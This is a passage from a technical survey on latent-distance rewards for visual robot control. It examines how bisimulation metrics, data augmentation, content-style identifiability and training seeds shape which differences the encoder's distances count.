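where $r_\pi$ is the average immediate reward. $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution of next states into the other, measured with $d_\pi$ itself. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) gives the usual training loss, the squared difference between $\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert$ and $d_\pi(s,s')$.

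Suppose the agent follows a shortest route to a goal and then stays there, earning 1 per step at the goal and 0 elsewhere. For a state $n$ steps away, the definition gives $d_n = 1 + \gamma d_{n-1}$ with $d_0 = 0$, so

$$d_n = \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma},$$

the same distance to the goal as in the value-based encoder. But two states on opposite sides of the goal, both $n$ steps away, are at distance zero from each other, because their rewards match at every step. An encoder that fits this metric perfectly can't tell them apart, so it is useless for reaching either of them as a new goal. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise notes that representations based on bisimulation don't support planning in the way that representations of the dynamics do.

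The same merging can erase something a person cares about. If neither the reward nor the robot's later behaviour depends on a vase, two states that differ only in whether the vase is broken are at distance zero. The designer can prevent this by including the vase in the reward, but only if they anticipate the problem. Averaging also hides differences, since a guaranteed reward of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 have the same $r_\pi$. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to correct this weakness.

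If the recordings contain no reward, every distance trained to track reward is zero. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, found that when rewards are sparse, the size of the encodings depends unstably on the reward signal. They limit the length of the latent vectors and add artificial rewards for exploration, so part of the geometry comes from these changes.

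Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, deliberately remove the reward term so that one encoder can serve many goals. The remaining recursion, by itself, makes every distance zero, because the largest distance between any two states, $D$, must satisfy $D \le \gamma D$. Since their loss allows this collapse, they add a term that keeps the encodings spread out. They found that the direction of greatest variance in DINOv2 features mostly encodes background and layout, so they require spread only in directions that background and layout don't dominate. The resulting distances therefore depend heavily on which variation the designer chose to protect.

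The new encoder ignored backgrounds. In PointMaze, five changes to the scene's appearance lowered DINO-WM's success by an average of 21.5% relative to the original scene. Training DINO-WM on randomly recoloured scenes reduced the drop to 7.8%, and the new encoder's success did not drop at all. In Push-T with only 1,000 training samples, the average drop was 7.8% with the new encoder instead of 47.6%, although the new encoder did worse in the original scene (36% success against 48%). An encoder of this kind may also treat a warning lamp as background if the lamp doesn't affect how anything moves, even when the goal photograph shows the lamp switched off.

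## How data augmentation decides which differences count

Data augmentation lets the designer choose what an encoder ignores. The designer alters each training image, for example by cropping it, shifting it a few pixels or changing its colours, and trains the encoder to encode the altered copy and the original identically. In effect, the designer is claiming that the two images show the same thing. Designers mostly choose augmentations because they make training work better, but with a latent-distance reward the choice also changes the goal.

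### Exact invariance

Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of augmentations. An encoder $f$ is invariant to them if

$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every observation } x \text{ and every } t \in \mathcal{T}.$$

*DeGuV* (2025) similarly aims to give a state and its visually perturbed version the same encoding in visual RL. If it succeeds, every perturbed copy of the goal image is at distance zero from the goal, so a robot that can physically produce such a copy gets the best possible reward.

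An invariant encoder $f$ also gives the same embedding to some images that no single augmentation connects. If augmentation $t$ turns image $a$ into the same picture that augmentation $t'$ makes from image $b$, then $f(a) = f(t(a)) = f(t'(b)) = f(b)$. The same holds for any two images linked by a chain of such pairs.

A robot's goal is to place the red block on a mark. The goal photograph shows the red block there and a blue block of the same shape and brightness 20 cm away. Shifting all hues by the same amount can't swap the two blocks' colours, because a shift that turns red into blue turns blue into green. An encoder invariant only to hue shifts can therefore still distinguish this arrangement from one with the blocks swapped. But colour distortion often includes converting some images to greyscale, which makes the two arrangements look identical, so an encoder that is exactly invariant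 to this distortion gives them the same encoding. A robot that swaps the blocks then gets a perfect score, while one that leaves the red block 1 cm off the mark doesn't. If the table held only the red block, the same augmentation would help the robot cope with changes in lighting without changing the task.

Random shifts can do the same to position. When an overhead camera sees one block on a plain table, shifting the image by 4 pixels looks like moving the block by 4 pixels. Ten such shifts add up to 40 pixels, so an exactly invariant encoder gives the block the same encoding almost anywhere in the frame. A mark painted on the table would prevent this, because shifts don't change the distance between the block and the mark. But if the encoder is also exactly invariant to crops that show only the block and bare table, it gives every block position the same encoding even with the mark there,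 because those crops look the same wherever the block stands.

### The content–style theorem

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved which of the hidden variables behind an image an ideally trained encoder keeps, in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They divide these variables into content $c$, which augmentation never changes, and style $s$, which it may change. Style may depend on content. An unknown function $g$ renders the image $x = g(c, s)$, and augmentation turns $x$ into $\tilde x = g(c, \tilde s)$.

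The encoder has as many outputs as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(f(x)).$$

The first term draws the two encodings together. The entropy $H$ is largest when the encodings fill the unit cube evenly, so subtracting it prevents collapse. InfoNCE approximates this loss when the number of random partners is large. According to the theorem, every smooth encoder that minimises the loss has the form $f(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible $h$, so the encoder keeps all the content and none of the style.

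The proof first shows that both terms can reach their best values at the same time. Darmois's rank construction, which is also used to show that nonlinear ICA has no unique solution, does this by converting the content into uniformly distributed variables that don't depend on style. Every other minimiser must therefore reach the best value on both terms. Its outputs can't depend on style, because augmentation would then make the two encodings differ. They must also be uniformly distributed over the cube, which forces $h$ to be invertible.

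The theorem assumes that the renderer is smooth and invertible, so that an image determines all its hidden variables. Those variables must be continuous, with positive density almost everywhere. Every style variable must have some chance of changing, and when it changes it must be able to take any value near the old one. The designer must know the number of content variables. In simulations, when an encoder had too many outputs, the extra ones encoded style, and when it had too few, it kept only a mixture of the content.

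The theorem determines which differences vanish from the latent space, but it puts almost no limit on the distances between the contents that remain. With a single content variable, $h$ must be the variable's rank in the data, in ascending or descending order, so the distance between two values is the share of the data between them. With two or more, composing $h$ with any smooth invertible map of the cube that preserves the uniform distribution gives another $h$ that the theorem allows. These maps include the rotations inside a ball that can reorder a goal's neighbours. Augmentation can therefore guarantee that a lamp's colour adds nothing to the distance, but it doesn't determine how much a centimetre of block error counts relative to a centimetre of arm error.

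In simulations with five content and five style variables, the encodings predicted content with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. Even a linear fit reached 0.98 in the most complicated setting, though it can't detect whether the encoder has stretched the content space. The score for style was 0.07 when all the variables were independent but 0.80 in the setting where style depended on content, presumably in part because content then helps predict style. A latent distance can therefore still vary with a feature that the designer tried to remove from the encoding.

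### Features that the loss crowds out

An encoder can also lose features that no augmentation was meant to remove. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained encoders on rendered images of seven kinds of object under a coloured spotlight, and measured how well the encodings predicted each variable. The scores for object class appear to be accuracies, where guessing would give 0.14. The other scores are $R^2$.

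| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object colour | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

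They conclude that crops make the encoder discard position as style, and that crops and colour distortion together leave object class as the only content. The scores don't fit that reading well. Small crops alone removed all information about the spotlight's position, but adding colour distortion to the crops brought its score back to 0.93, so invariance to crops can't explain the loss. A better explanation is a shortcut. Background colour survives every crop and is enough to match two views of the same image, so the encoder learned little else. The paper also raises this explanation when it discusses why single augmentations lost the object's class.

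This is often called feature suppression, and the values of the contrastive loss show how it can happen. With 256 candidates, guessing gives an InfoNCE loss of $\log 256 \approx 5.5$. If the background takes 1,000 distinguishable colours, usually no other candidate has the matching colour, so an encoder that records only colour reduces the loss to about 0.17. Recording the object's position as well can reduce it by at most that remaining 0.17. The problem does not arise in the theorem, because its entropy term rewards keeping all the content, however easy the matching is. A latent-distance reward based on an encoder trained with crops alone would be nearly useless for the task of moving an object, although the designer never declared position irrelevant.

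Some augmentations can also train the encoder to ignore more differences than the designer intends. Rotating an image by 180 degrees to make the encoder ignore an object's orientation also moves an object on the left to the right. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that image-level changes can affect the underlying variables in unexpected ways, and advise particular care in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging.

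### Augmentation strength as a weight

Weak augmentations needn't produce exact invariance, even at the optimum. When a contrastive loss pairs altered copies of the same image, the best score for two copies is the logarithm of the ratio between how often they occur as a pair and how often they would by chance. Two copies may well come from the same original if the block's position differs by 2 pixels, but almost certainly don't if it differs by 40, so the score keeps information about position.

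A simple case gives the exact weight. Let augmentation add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$ to each feature $a_i$ of the image, and let the data spread each feature evenly over a much wider range. The difference between two copies of one image then has variance $2\sigma_i^2$. If the critic is minus the squared latent distance, the optimal encoder satisfies

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert^2 \approx \sum_i \frac{(a_i - a_i')^2}{4\sigma_i^2}.$$

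The augmentation strengths chosen by the designer now determine how much each kind of difference counts relative to the others, as the spread of the data did under whitening. Doubling the size of the random shifts reduces the weight of position to a quarter.

For example, suppose a robot can either place the block exactly and leave on a lamp that brightens the scene by 0.2, or turn off the lamp, as in the goal photograph, and leave the block 6 pixels from its target. With $\sigma$ at 2 pixels for shifts and 0.1 for brightness, the squared distances to the goal are 1 and 2.25, so the robot places the block. Halving $\sigma$ for brightness to 0.05 raises the first squared distance to 4, so the robot turns off the lamp instead.

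A feature that no augmentation changes has $\sigma_i = 0$, so the formula gives it unlimited weight. Real networks can't reach that limit, and encoders with unit-length outputs can follow the formula only approximately. But the formula is still consistent with the crop experiment, where background colour, which cropping left unchanged, dominated the encoding.

### Which augmentations help visual control

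Three methods from 2020 helped make augmentation standard in visual RL. RAD trains the agent on altered images. CURL adds a contrastive loss that, as *Now You See That* (2026) describes it, makes the encodings of two altered views informative about each other. DrQ pads an 84 by 84 image by 4 pixels and crops it back to 84 by 84 at a random position. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that random crops helped more than some other augmentations, but that their effect depends heavily on the task.

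Spatial augmentation seems to do harm in one platform game. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) changed only the game's appearance between training and testing. Without augmentation, an agent that succeeded in 86% of training episodes succeeded in 1% when they shifted all hues by 180 degrees. Training with random patches of colour over the image improved results in seven of the eight hardest settings. With random crops resized to the full frame, the same algorithm barely learned. It succeeded in about 1% of training episodes, while a policy that always runs right and jumps succeeds in 59%.

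Cherepanov and colleagues think the crops destroyed the information about screen position that the agent needs to judge distances and time its jumps. The comparison between patches and crops supports this, because only the augmentation differed. CURL, DrQ and the related method SVEA also failed, but they use different learning algorithms, so their failures may have other causes.

Mild shifts can help even on tasks that depend on position. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (Grooten and Vanschoren, 2026) compares two augmentations on two vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. One augmentation shifts a 224-pixel image by up to 10 pixels, and the other overlays a random photograph, blended at equal strength. The table gives success rates on simulated tasks with altered images.

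| Model | Altered at test time | No augmentation | Overlay | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Sensor noise | 40.7% | 67.8% | 54.4% |
| π0.5 | Camera viewpoint | 45.7% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| π0.5 | Average of five kinds | 73.9% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Sensor noise | 50.4% | 59.3% | 58.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Camera viewpoint | 39.4% | 34.0% | 58.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Average of five kinds | 66.0% | 66.0% | 76.0% |

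These gains came from altering only the images given to the critic, which estimates the expected return. When the part that chooses actions also received overlaid images, success fell to 0.1% for both models. The visual network stayed frozen, so augmentation changed the value estimates and not the image encodings. For π0.5, average success peaked at an overlay strength of 0.5, compared with 77.0% at 0.1 and 76.6% at 0.9. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

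An augmentation tends to help most against the kind of change it imitates. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that random recolouring worked better when test scenes changed colour, and overlays worked better against video backgrounds. In *ExoGS* (2026), which trains robots on synthetic images, colour jitter gave the largest gain because synthetic and real colours differ persistently. But in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026), adding colour jitter reduced the performance gap caused by distracting objects and new backgrounds only from 0.60 to 0.55. More elaborate alterations can do better against distractors. *Augmentron* (2026) replaced half of a real robot's training data with augmented data, and success with distractors rose from 18.0% to 45.3%.

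Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, have the designer specify both kinds of difference. One altered view keeps the pixels of the robot, the target object and the plate, and replaces everything else with another background. Another view moves the target object. Training penalises the policy for changing its actions in the first view and rewards it, up to a cap, for changing them in the second:

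$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{invariance}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sensitivity}}.$$

On a simulated pick-and-place task with four kinds of unfamiliar scene, π0.5's average success rate was 46.3% with ordinary RL, 58.9% with the invariance term alone, 48.0% with the sensitivity term alone and 62.9% with both. Without the sensitivity term, an invariance weight of 1 worked better than 0, 2 or 4. The method needs a mask that separates the objects that matter from the rest, so the designer has to name the objects that matter. *Beyond Appearance Shifts* (2026) corrects an action only when the image's surface features have changed a lot and its higher-level features haven't, so it doesn't need a fixed label for irrelevant changes.

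All these policies learned from task rewards or demonstrations, which penalise a network for ignoring something the task requires. The platform agents' failure at least showed that something was wrong. But with a latent-distance reward, an agent whose encoder ignores the block's colour gets full reward for moving the wrong block.

### An augmentation-invariant distance

Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations*, build a reward from encodings of augmented images. They train a VAE to reconstruct the original image from an altered copy, together with a model that predicts the next encoding from the action. They define the distance between two images as the Euclidean distance between the encodings of their altered copies.

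This loss doesn't necessarily erase position, even with random shifts. If a shifted copy shows the block at pixel 50 and shifts are at most 4 pixels, the block was between pixels 46 and 54 in the original. The encoder has to keep that estimate to reconstruct the original well, whereas exact invariance would discard it.

To compare distances, Zhao and colleagues placed an agent at three positions in a U-shaped maze.

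| Distance | Nearby pair | Distant pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Pixels | 4.102 | 4.178 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.180 | 0.0153 | 11.8 |
| Their method | 1.092 | 2.255 | 0.48 |

The two pairs had nearly the same pixel distance, and the VAE distance was almost 12 times as large for the nearby position as for the distant one. The new distance was correctly smaller for the nearby position. But Zhao and colleagues switched augmentation off for this comparison, so it gives no evidence about augmentation. They attribute the VAE's error to its lack of information about transitions. The comparison also uses only three positions and treats straight-line distance as correct, although the agent may have to travel farther than that in a U-shaped maze.

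Their reward uses the distance only to check whether the agent is close to a successful demonstration. The agent gets a bonus if its encoding lies within $\epsilon$ of the nearest demonstration frame, and the bonus is larger when that frame is nearer the end of the demonstration. They set $\epsilon$ to the average distance between consecutive demonstration frames, much as Davchev and colleagues set their success radius, and recompute it as the encoder changes. The agent also still gets a separate reward for completing the task. With five demonstrations, a real robot arm learned to open a drawer in about two and a half hours.

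### Learning the split between content and style

Under the content–style theorem, the learned representation excludes style, but the distances between contents remain undetermined. LeJEPA's Gaussian theory determines all distances but allows every coordinate to mix content and style. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of training data: pairs of successive observations, and pairs that share content but differ in style.

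Fitting the images alone can't separate content from style. Replacing the content $c$ by $c + s^2$ loses no information, because a decoder that knows $s$ can subtract $s^2$ again. Two scenes with $c = 2$ and styles 1 and 2 would then have "contents" 3 and 6. Under LeJEPA's assumptions, prediction excludes this distortion and leaves only a rotation or reflection $Q$ of all the variables together. The part of the encoding reserved for content is then

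$$r_c = A_{cc}\,c + A_{cs}\,s,$$

where the two matrices are blocks of $Q$. In a pair with the same content, $r_c$ differs by $A_{cs}\,\Delta s$. If the style changes $\Delta s$ cover every direction across the pairs, requiring $r_c$ to agree forces $A_{cs} = 0$. Because $Q$ preserves lengths, content must also vanish from the style part. Each part is therefore a rotation or reflection of the true variables, and distances within it are fixed.

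A designer could use this split to choose how much style counts:

$$d^2 = \lVert r_c - r_c^*\rVert^2 + w\,\lVert r_s - r_s^*\rVert^2,$$

where the stars mark the goal's encoding. Setting $w = 0$ ignores style, and $w = 1$ gives the ordinary LeJEPA distance. Within the content part, the block and the arm still count in proportion to how little each varies in the data.

The pairs have to vary enough for the split to be reliable. If the squared disagreement in $r_c$ averages at most $\varepsilon$, and style changes have a mean square of at least $\mu$ in every direction, then the total size of $A_{cs}$ is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\mu}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 0.1 for $\mu = 1$ but 1 for $\mu = 0.01$, which is large enough for a style variable to enter the content part at full strength. Hua and colleagues give an example in which a camera and lights always change in a fixed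 combination, so another combination of the two can't be distinguished from content.

In a synthetic Gaussian world, the method recovered content with an $R^2$ of 0.998. The same encoder reached 0.961 without matched pairs and 0.713 with shuffled pairs. Hua and colleagues then trained policies to imitate demonstrations of a simulated robot pushing a cube, and moved the camera at test time. The policies succeeded 25.0% of the time with a LeJEPA encoding, 71.5% with the content part alone and 75.3% with both parts. These policies therefore didn't need style to be removed, because they could learn to ignore it. A planner that minimises latent distance can't learn to do this, and they didn't test one. The theorem also takes the matched pairs as given, but they depend on the task. For example, a change of camera angle is style for a robot pushing a cube but content for one whose job is to aim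 the camera.

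## How distances vary with seed, architecture and hyperparameters

Even when a loss does not determine latent geometry, training can produce much the same geometry every time, because the architecture and optimiser make some solutions more likely than others. To measure how much the geometry varies in practice, researchers retrain a model on the same data with the same loss, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data.

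### Thirty retrained models

Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models that differed only in their seeds. They drew 100 random pairs of test images, used the same pairs for every model, and measured the straight-line and the geodesic distance between the two encodings in each pair. (By their theorem, geodesic distance does not depend on the latent coordinates.) For each pair they then computed the coefficient of variation,

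$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distance over the 30 models. If three models put a pair at distances 8, 10 and 12, for example, the CV is 0.2.

The first run of the experiment used three classes of MNIST handwritten digits, two latent coordinates and an injective decoder. The second used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with 64 latent coordinates and an ordinary VAE decoder that may not be injective. In both runs, the CVs of the geodesic distances had a lower mean and a narrower spread. The t statistic, which divides the difference between the two mean CVs by its standard error, was −8.64 for MNIST and −22.33 for CelebA.

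The p-value reported beside both statistics is 1.00 because Syrota and colleagues used their own claim, that geodesic distances vary less, as the null hypothesis. Researchers normally take the opposite of their claim as the null and try to reject it. Here, a p-value of 1.00 means only that the data are consistent with the claim, which could also be true of a tiny, uninformative experiment. The t statistics provide the evidence. Their negative sign shows that geodesic distances varied less, and their size shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. With the usual null hypothesis, −8.64 would give a p-value far below one in a million. The 100 CVs all come from the same 30 models, so they aren't independent and the statistics somewhat overstate the certainty, but both are large enough to remain significant after a considerable correction.

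The CV is still an indirect measure of whether retraining changes which outcome a reward favors. If three models place outcome A at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the goal and outcome B at 2, 4 and 6, both CVs are 0.5, yet A is closer to the goal in every model. If two models instead place A at 1.00 and 1.02 and B at 1.01 both times, the CVs are below 2%, but A is closer in the first model and B in the second. The experiment shows that retraining changes Euclidean distances more than geodesic ones, but not how often retraining would change what a robot does.

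### Seeds and disentangled coordinates

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) had already shown that the seed matters in an earlier and much larger study, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They examined VAEs designed for disentanglement, where each latent coordinate follows one factor of the scene, such as an object's size or colour. They first proved that the data alone can't guarantee disentanglement. As in Hyvärinen and Pajunen's result for nonlinear ICA, a model with disentangled coordinates has equivalents that fit equally well but mix all the coordinates together.

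Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, combining six training objectives, six regularisation strengths and 50 seeds on seven data sets. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and they attribute the rest to the seed. Scores varied so much between seeds that a model trained with a bad setting often beat one trained with a good setting. They found no way to recognise the good runs without labels for the true factors, because neither the reconstruction error nor the other training scores they tried reliably identified them.

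The remaining 41% is variation in disentanglement scores, not in distances. Rotating latent space by 45 degrees can greatly lower a disentanglement score without changing any Euclidean distance, so some of the instability in the study may not affect distances.

Locatello and colleagues recommended moving beyond unlabelled, unordered images and named three promising sources of extra information: interaction, known groupings of images, and time. Later identifiability results use all three. The Gaussian theory of LeJEPA relies on successive observations, *I Act Therefore I Am* on actions, and *SplitJEPA* on pairs that share content. Syrota and colleagues instead sought reproducible distances between points, without requiring reproducible coordinates.

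### Simple maps between trained encoders

Separately trained latent spaces often resemble each other, even though the impossibility theorem allows them to differ. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same autoencoder on MNIST several times with a two-dimensional latent space. The resulting spaces looked like rotated or reflected copies of one another, with roughly the same distances between points. Moschella and colleagues attribute this similarity to biases in the optimisation.

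"Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication" replaces each latent vector with a list of its cosine similarities to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the latent space leaves the list unchanged. One test compared two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, using about 20,000 shared words and 300 anchors. The average cosine similarity between each word's two vectors was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 in the anchor-based ones. The sets of nearest neighbours agreed much less, with an overlap score of 0.34 to 0.39 out of 1. Two spaces can therefore match well overall and still differ in which points are closest. The seed alone doesn't explain the difference here, because the two models were also trained on different text.

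This is compatible with the results of Syrota and colleagues. A change in overall scale between runs affects the coefficient of variation but not cosines, and geodesic distance can still vary less than cosines that are only "nearly the same".

Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, replaced the cosine with a distance based on decoded images. They trained pairs of autoencoders from different initial weights and tried to match the two encodings of each of 10,000 test images. The new distance matched them almost perfectly with few anchors, and consistently beat the cosine on three image data sets. To save time, the method decodes points along the straight latent line and adds up the changes between them, rather than searching for the shortest path (the geodesic). With only eight steps, this ranked pairs of images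 almost exactly as the true geodesic did (rank correlation above 0.99 on a sample of 100 images). Decoded distances could therefore be fast enough for a planner with thousands of candidates. But the shortcut loses the exact guarantee, because a line that is straight in one latent space may be curved in another.

JEPAs show a similar regularity. In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang and colleagues trained pairs of models on different views of the same things, such as toys photographed from angles 160 degrees apart. They fitted a matrix $W$ so that $Wz^{(1)}$ predicts $z^{(2)}$, where $z^{(1)}$ and $z^{(2)}$ are the two models' encodings of the same toy. On toys they hadn't used for the fit, $W$ explained 89% of the variance. When they used the inverse of $W$ to convert the second model's encodings to the first model's coordinates, the two models' distances between toys had a rank correlation of 0.87.

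That correlation describes corrected distances, but a latent planner uses uncorrected ones. The fitted $W$ had a condition number of 1.68, so it stretches one direction 1.68 times as much as another. Suppose the goal is at the origin, the stretched direction encodes the block's error, and an unstretched direction encodes the arm's error.

| | First encoder | Distance | Second encoder | Distance |
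|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block off its mark, arm exact | (1, 0) | 1.00 | (1.68, 0) | 1.68 |
| Block exact, arm out of place | (0, 1.3) | 1.30 | (0, 1.3) | 1.30 |

A linear map relates these encoders perfectly, and undoing it makes all their distances equal. If it is not undone, the robot goes to the first outcome with the first encoder and to the other outcome with the second. Zhang and colleagues gave every coordinate the same variance before they fitted $W$, so the stretch between two raw latent spaces can exceed 1.68.

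Even after correction, a fairly good linear fit doesn't ensure similar distances. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled the images' pixels, the fit still explained 62% of the variance, but the rank correlation of distances fell to 0.28. Their evidence that JEPAs align especially well is also mixed. On the toys, MoCo v3, a contrastive method, aligned better, with 99% of variance explained. For JEPAs on ImageNet, the paper gives two very different values, 87% and 49%.

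### Width, regulariser and backbone

Designers also choose the number of latent coordinates, often without knowing how many the task needs. Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's success levels off as the latent space gets wider, but *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues, 2026) found that success can fall. Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues retrained LeWorldModel with two sizes of vision transformer (ViT), a common type of image network, and averaged the results over three seeds. The table compares success at the best width, given in brackets, with success at the largest.

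| Task | ViT-Tiny, best width | ViT-Tiny, 192 | ViT-Small, best width | ViT-Small, 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 95.0% (32) | 88.2% | 96.5% (32) | 83.2% |
| Push-T | 92.7% (160) | 92.7% | 94.2% (256) | 92.8% |
| Reacher | 84.5% (160) | 83.7% | 85.8% (64) | 84.7% |
| Cube | 72.3% (96) | 68.7% | 70.5% (16) | 69.3% |

In TwoRoom, changing the width of the larger network lowered the success rate by 13 points, while changing the network at a width of 32 made a difference of only 1.5 points. Elsewhere width mattered little. We can't tell from success rates whether the distance or the predictions got worse, and Achituve and colleagues suggest that wide encodings are harder to predict. A simulation with four known variables suggests that width also affects the geometry. A linear map recovered the variables with an $R^2$ of 0.98 from four latent coordinates, but only 0.90 from eight. This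 is consistent with the theory of LeJEPA, which assumes that the number of latent coordinates matches the number of true variables.

Their own method orders the coordinates by usefulness and plans with only the first few. In TwoRoom, planning with 8 of the 192 coordinates succeeded in every trial. The number of coordinates the method selects can differ between seeds, though only between neighbouring options, so the seed can affect which coordinates count toward the distance.

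Encoders that plan about equally well under one distance can respond quite differently to a change of distance, depending on the regulariser, the loss term that prevents collapse. Jang and Ryoo trained versions of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom with the SIGReg regulariser replaced or removed, and tuned them until they planned about equally well with plain Euclidean distance. They then applied their projection, which keeps only the most predictable directions. With a regulariser that favours sparse, non-negative encodings, the projection gave 87% of the improvement it gave with SIGReg. It gave no improvement in a version with no regulariser, which avoids collapse by not letting the prediction target adapt.

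Tuning the regulariser on one task can also affect the geometry used for others. PLDM, a world model that Maes and colleagues used for comparison, has six adjustable loss weights. They tried 256 configurations on Push-T and used the best one for every task. The distances PLDM uses to move a cube therefore depend partly on which weights worked best for pushing a T-shaped block.

How well latent distance works can depend on the backbone, the main image network, and the ranking of backbones can change from one test to the next. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, combined five frozen backbones with the same predictor design and planner, and checked whether latent distance ranked an expert's next actions ahead of at least 90% of random alternatives. When the planner looked five steps ahead, this worked for targets up to five steps away with some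 backbones and ten with others. DINOv2 came first in that test, but fourth when the alternatives were small perturbations of the expert's actions. V-JEPA 2.1 was in the top two in all three of the paper's comparisons. *LaLa-World* (2026) also reports that which of two DINO encoders is better for planning depends on the benchmark. Backbones in such comparisons differ in pretraining data, objective and feature format all at once, so the results don't show which of these is responsible.

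### What researchers usually mean by seeds

Few published studies retrain an encoder with different seeds and compare how the copies rank the same outcomes. Many papers report results over several seeds, but the seeds often control something other than the encoder's training. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) follows a benchmark protocol that keeps one trained model and varies only the planner's random numbers. The standard deviations in its main tables, mostly 1 to 5 percentage points, therefore don't measure variation between encoders. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) ranked four encoders in the same order in all three of its training runs, but the runs retrained the robot's policy on top of frozen encoders.

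In a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a highly significant advantage in planning within one room on one trained model ($p = 3.4 \times 10^{-8}$), but a disadvantage of 6.4 percentage points on another. The p-value accounted for variation between trials but not between models. The two models didn't differ only in seed, so the cause of the reversal is unknown, and the reproduction used a single seed throughout. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) found that ranking four trained models by long-range success gave the same order as ranking them by how well latent distance tracked true distance. This is only suggestive, because each model had one seed and the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24.

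Some results were stable when researchers retrained the encoder with different seeds. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), plain LeWorldModel averaged 0.3% success over three training seeds on a task with little visible motion. Training the encoder to reveal which action the agent had taken raised this to 29.8%, with a spread of about half a percentage point. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* compared two training methods in a U-shaped maze, with five seeds each. One method's distances matched travel distance better than the other's in every seed, although results on a test of local progress toward the goal varied more.

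Other results depended heavily on the seed. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes a robot that learns a reward by distinguishing demonstrations from its own attempts. When the reward and value losses also trained the encoder, the latent space collapsed in four of five seeds. During a collapse, the reward no longer separated demonstrations from the robot's attempts, and total successes fell by more than half.

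Final success rates can vary more between seeds than they appear to. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) describes the variance between seeds as small for four goal-conditioned algorithms, with averages of 0.0025 to 0.0043 on four tasks. These correspond to typical standard deviations of 5 to 7 percentage points, larger than many of the differences between methods in this field.

Models that predict behaviour about equally well can also learn different rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) infers rewards from people's recorded choices. For its main family of methods, accuracy at predicting the top choice varied by at most half a percentage point across three seeds. Yet the rewards that one of these methods learned with two seeds correlated at only 0.80. These aren't latent-distance rewards, but latent-distance rewards could also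 vary this way.

*Traj-LeWM* (2026) provides the closest available comparison of rankings. It uses two trained models, LeWorldModel and a variant, to score the same candidate action sequences by the distance from the final encoding to the goal. The top-ranked candidate was the same for both models in 87.5% of cases in Cube and Reacher, 83.3% in Push-T and 56.3% in TwoRoom. The models were trained with different objectives, and errors in their predictions may also contribute to the disagreements, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the seed.

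### A test of rank agreement

A more direct test needs only trained encoders and a set of images:

1. Train several encoders, say ten, that differ only in their seeds.
2. For each goal, collect images of the same candidate outcomes. Taking them from a simulator, not from a predictor, keeps prediction errors out of the comparison.
3. Let each encoder rank the outcomes by its own distance to the goal, without aligning the encoders first.
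4. Compute Kendall's tau for every two encoders and average over goals.

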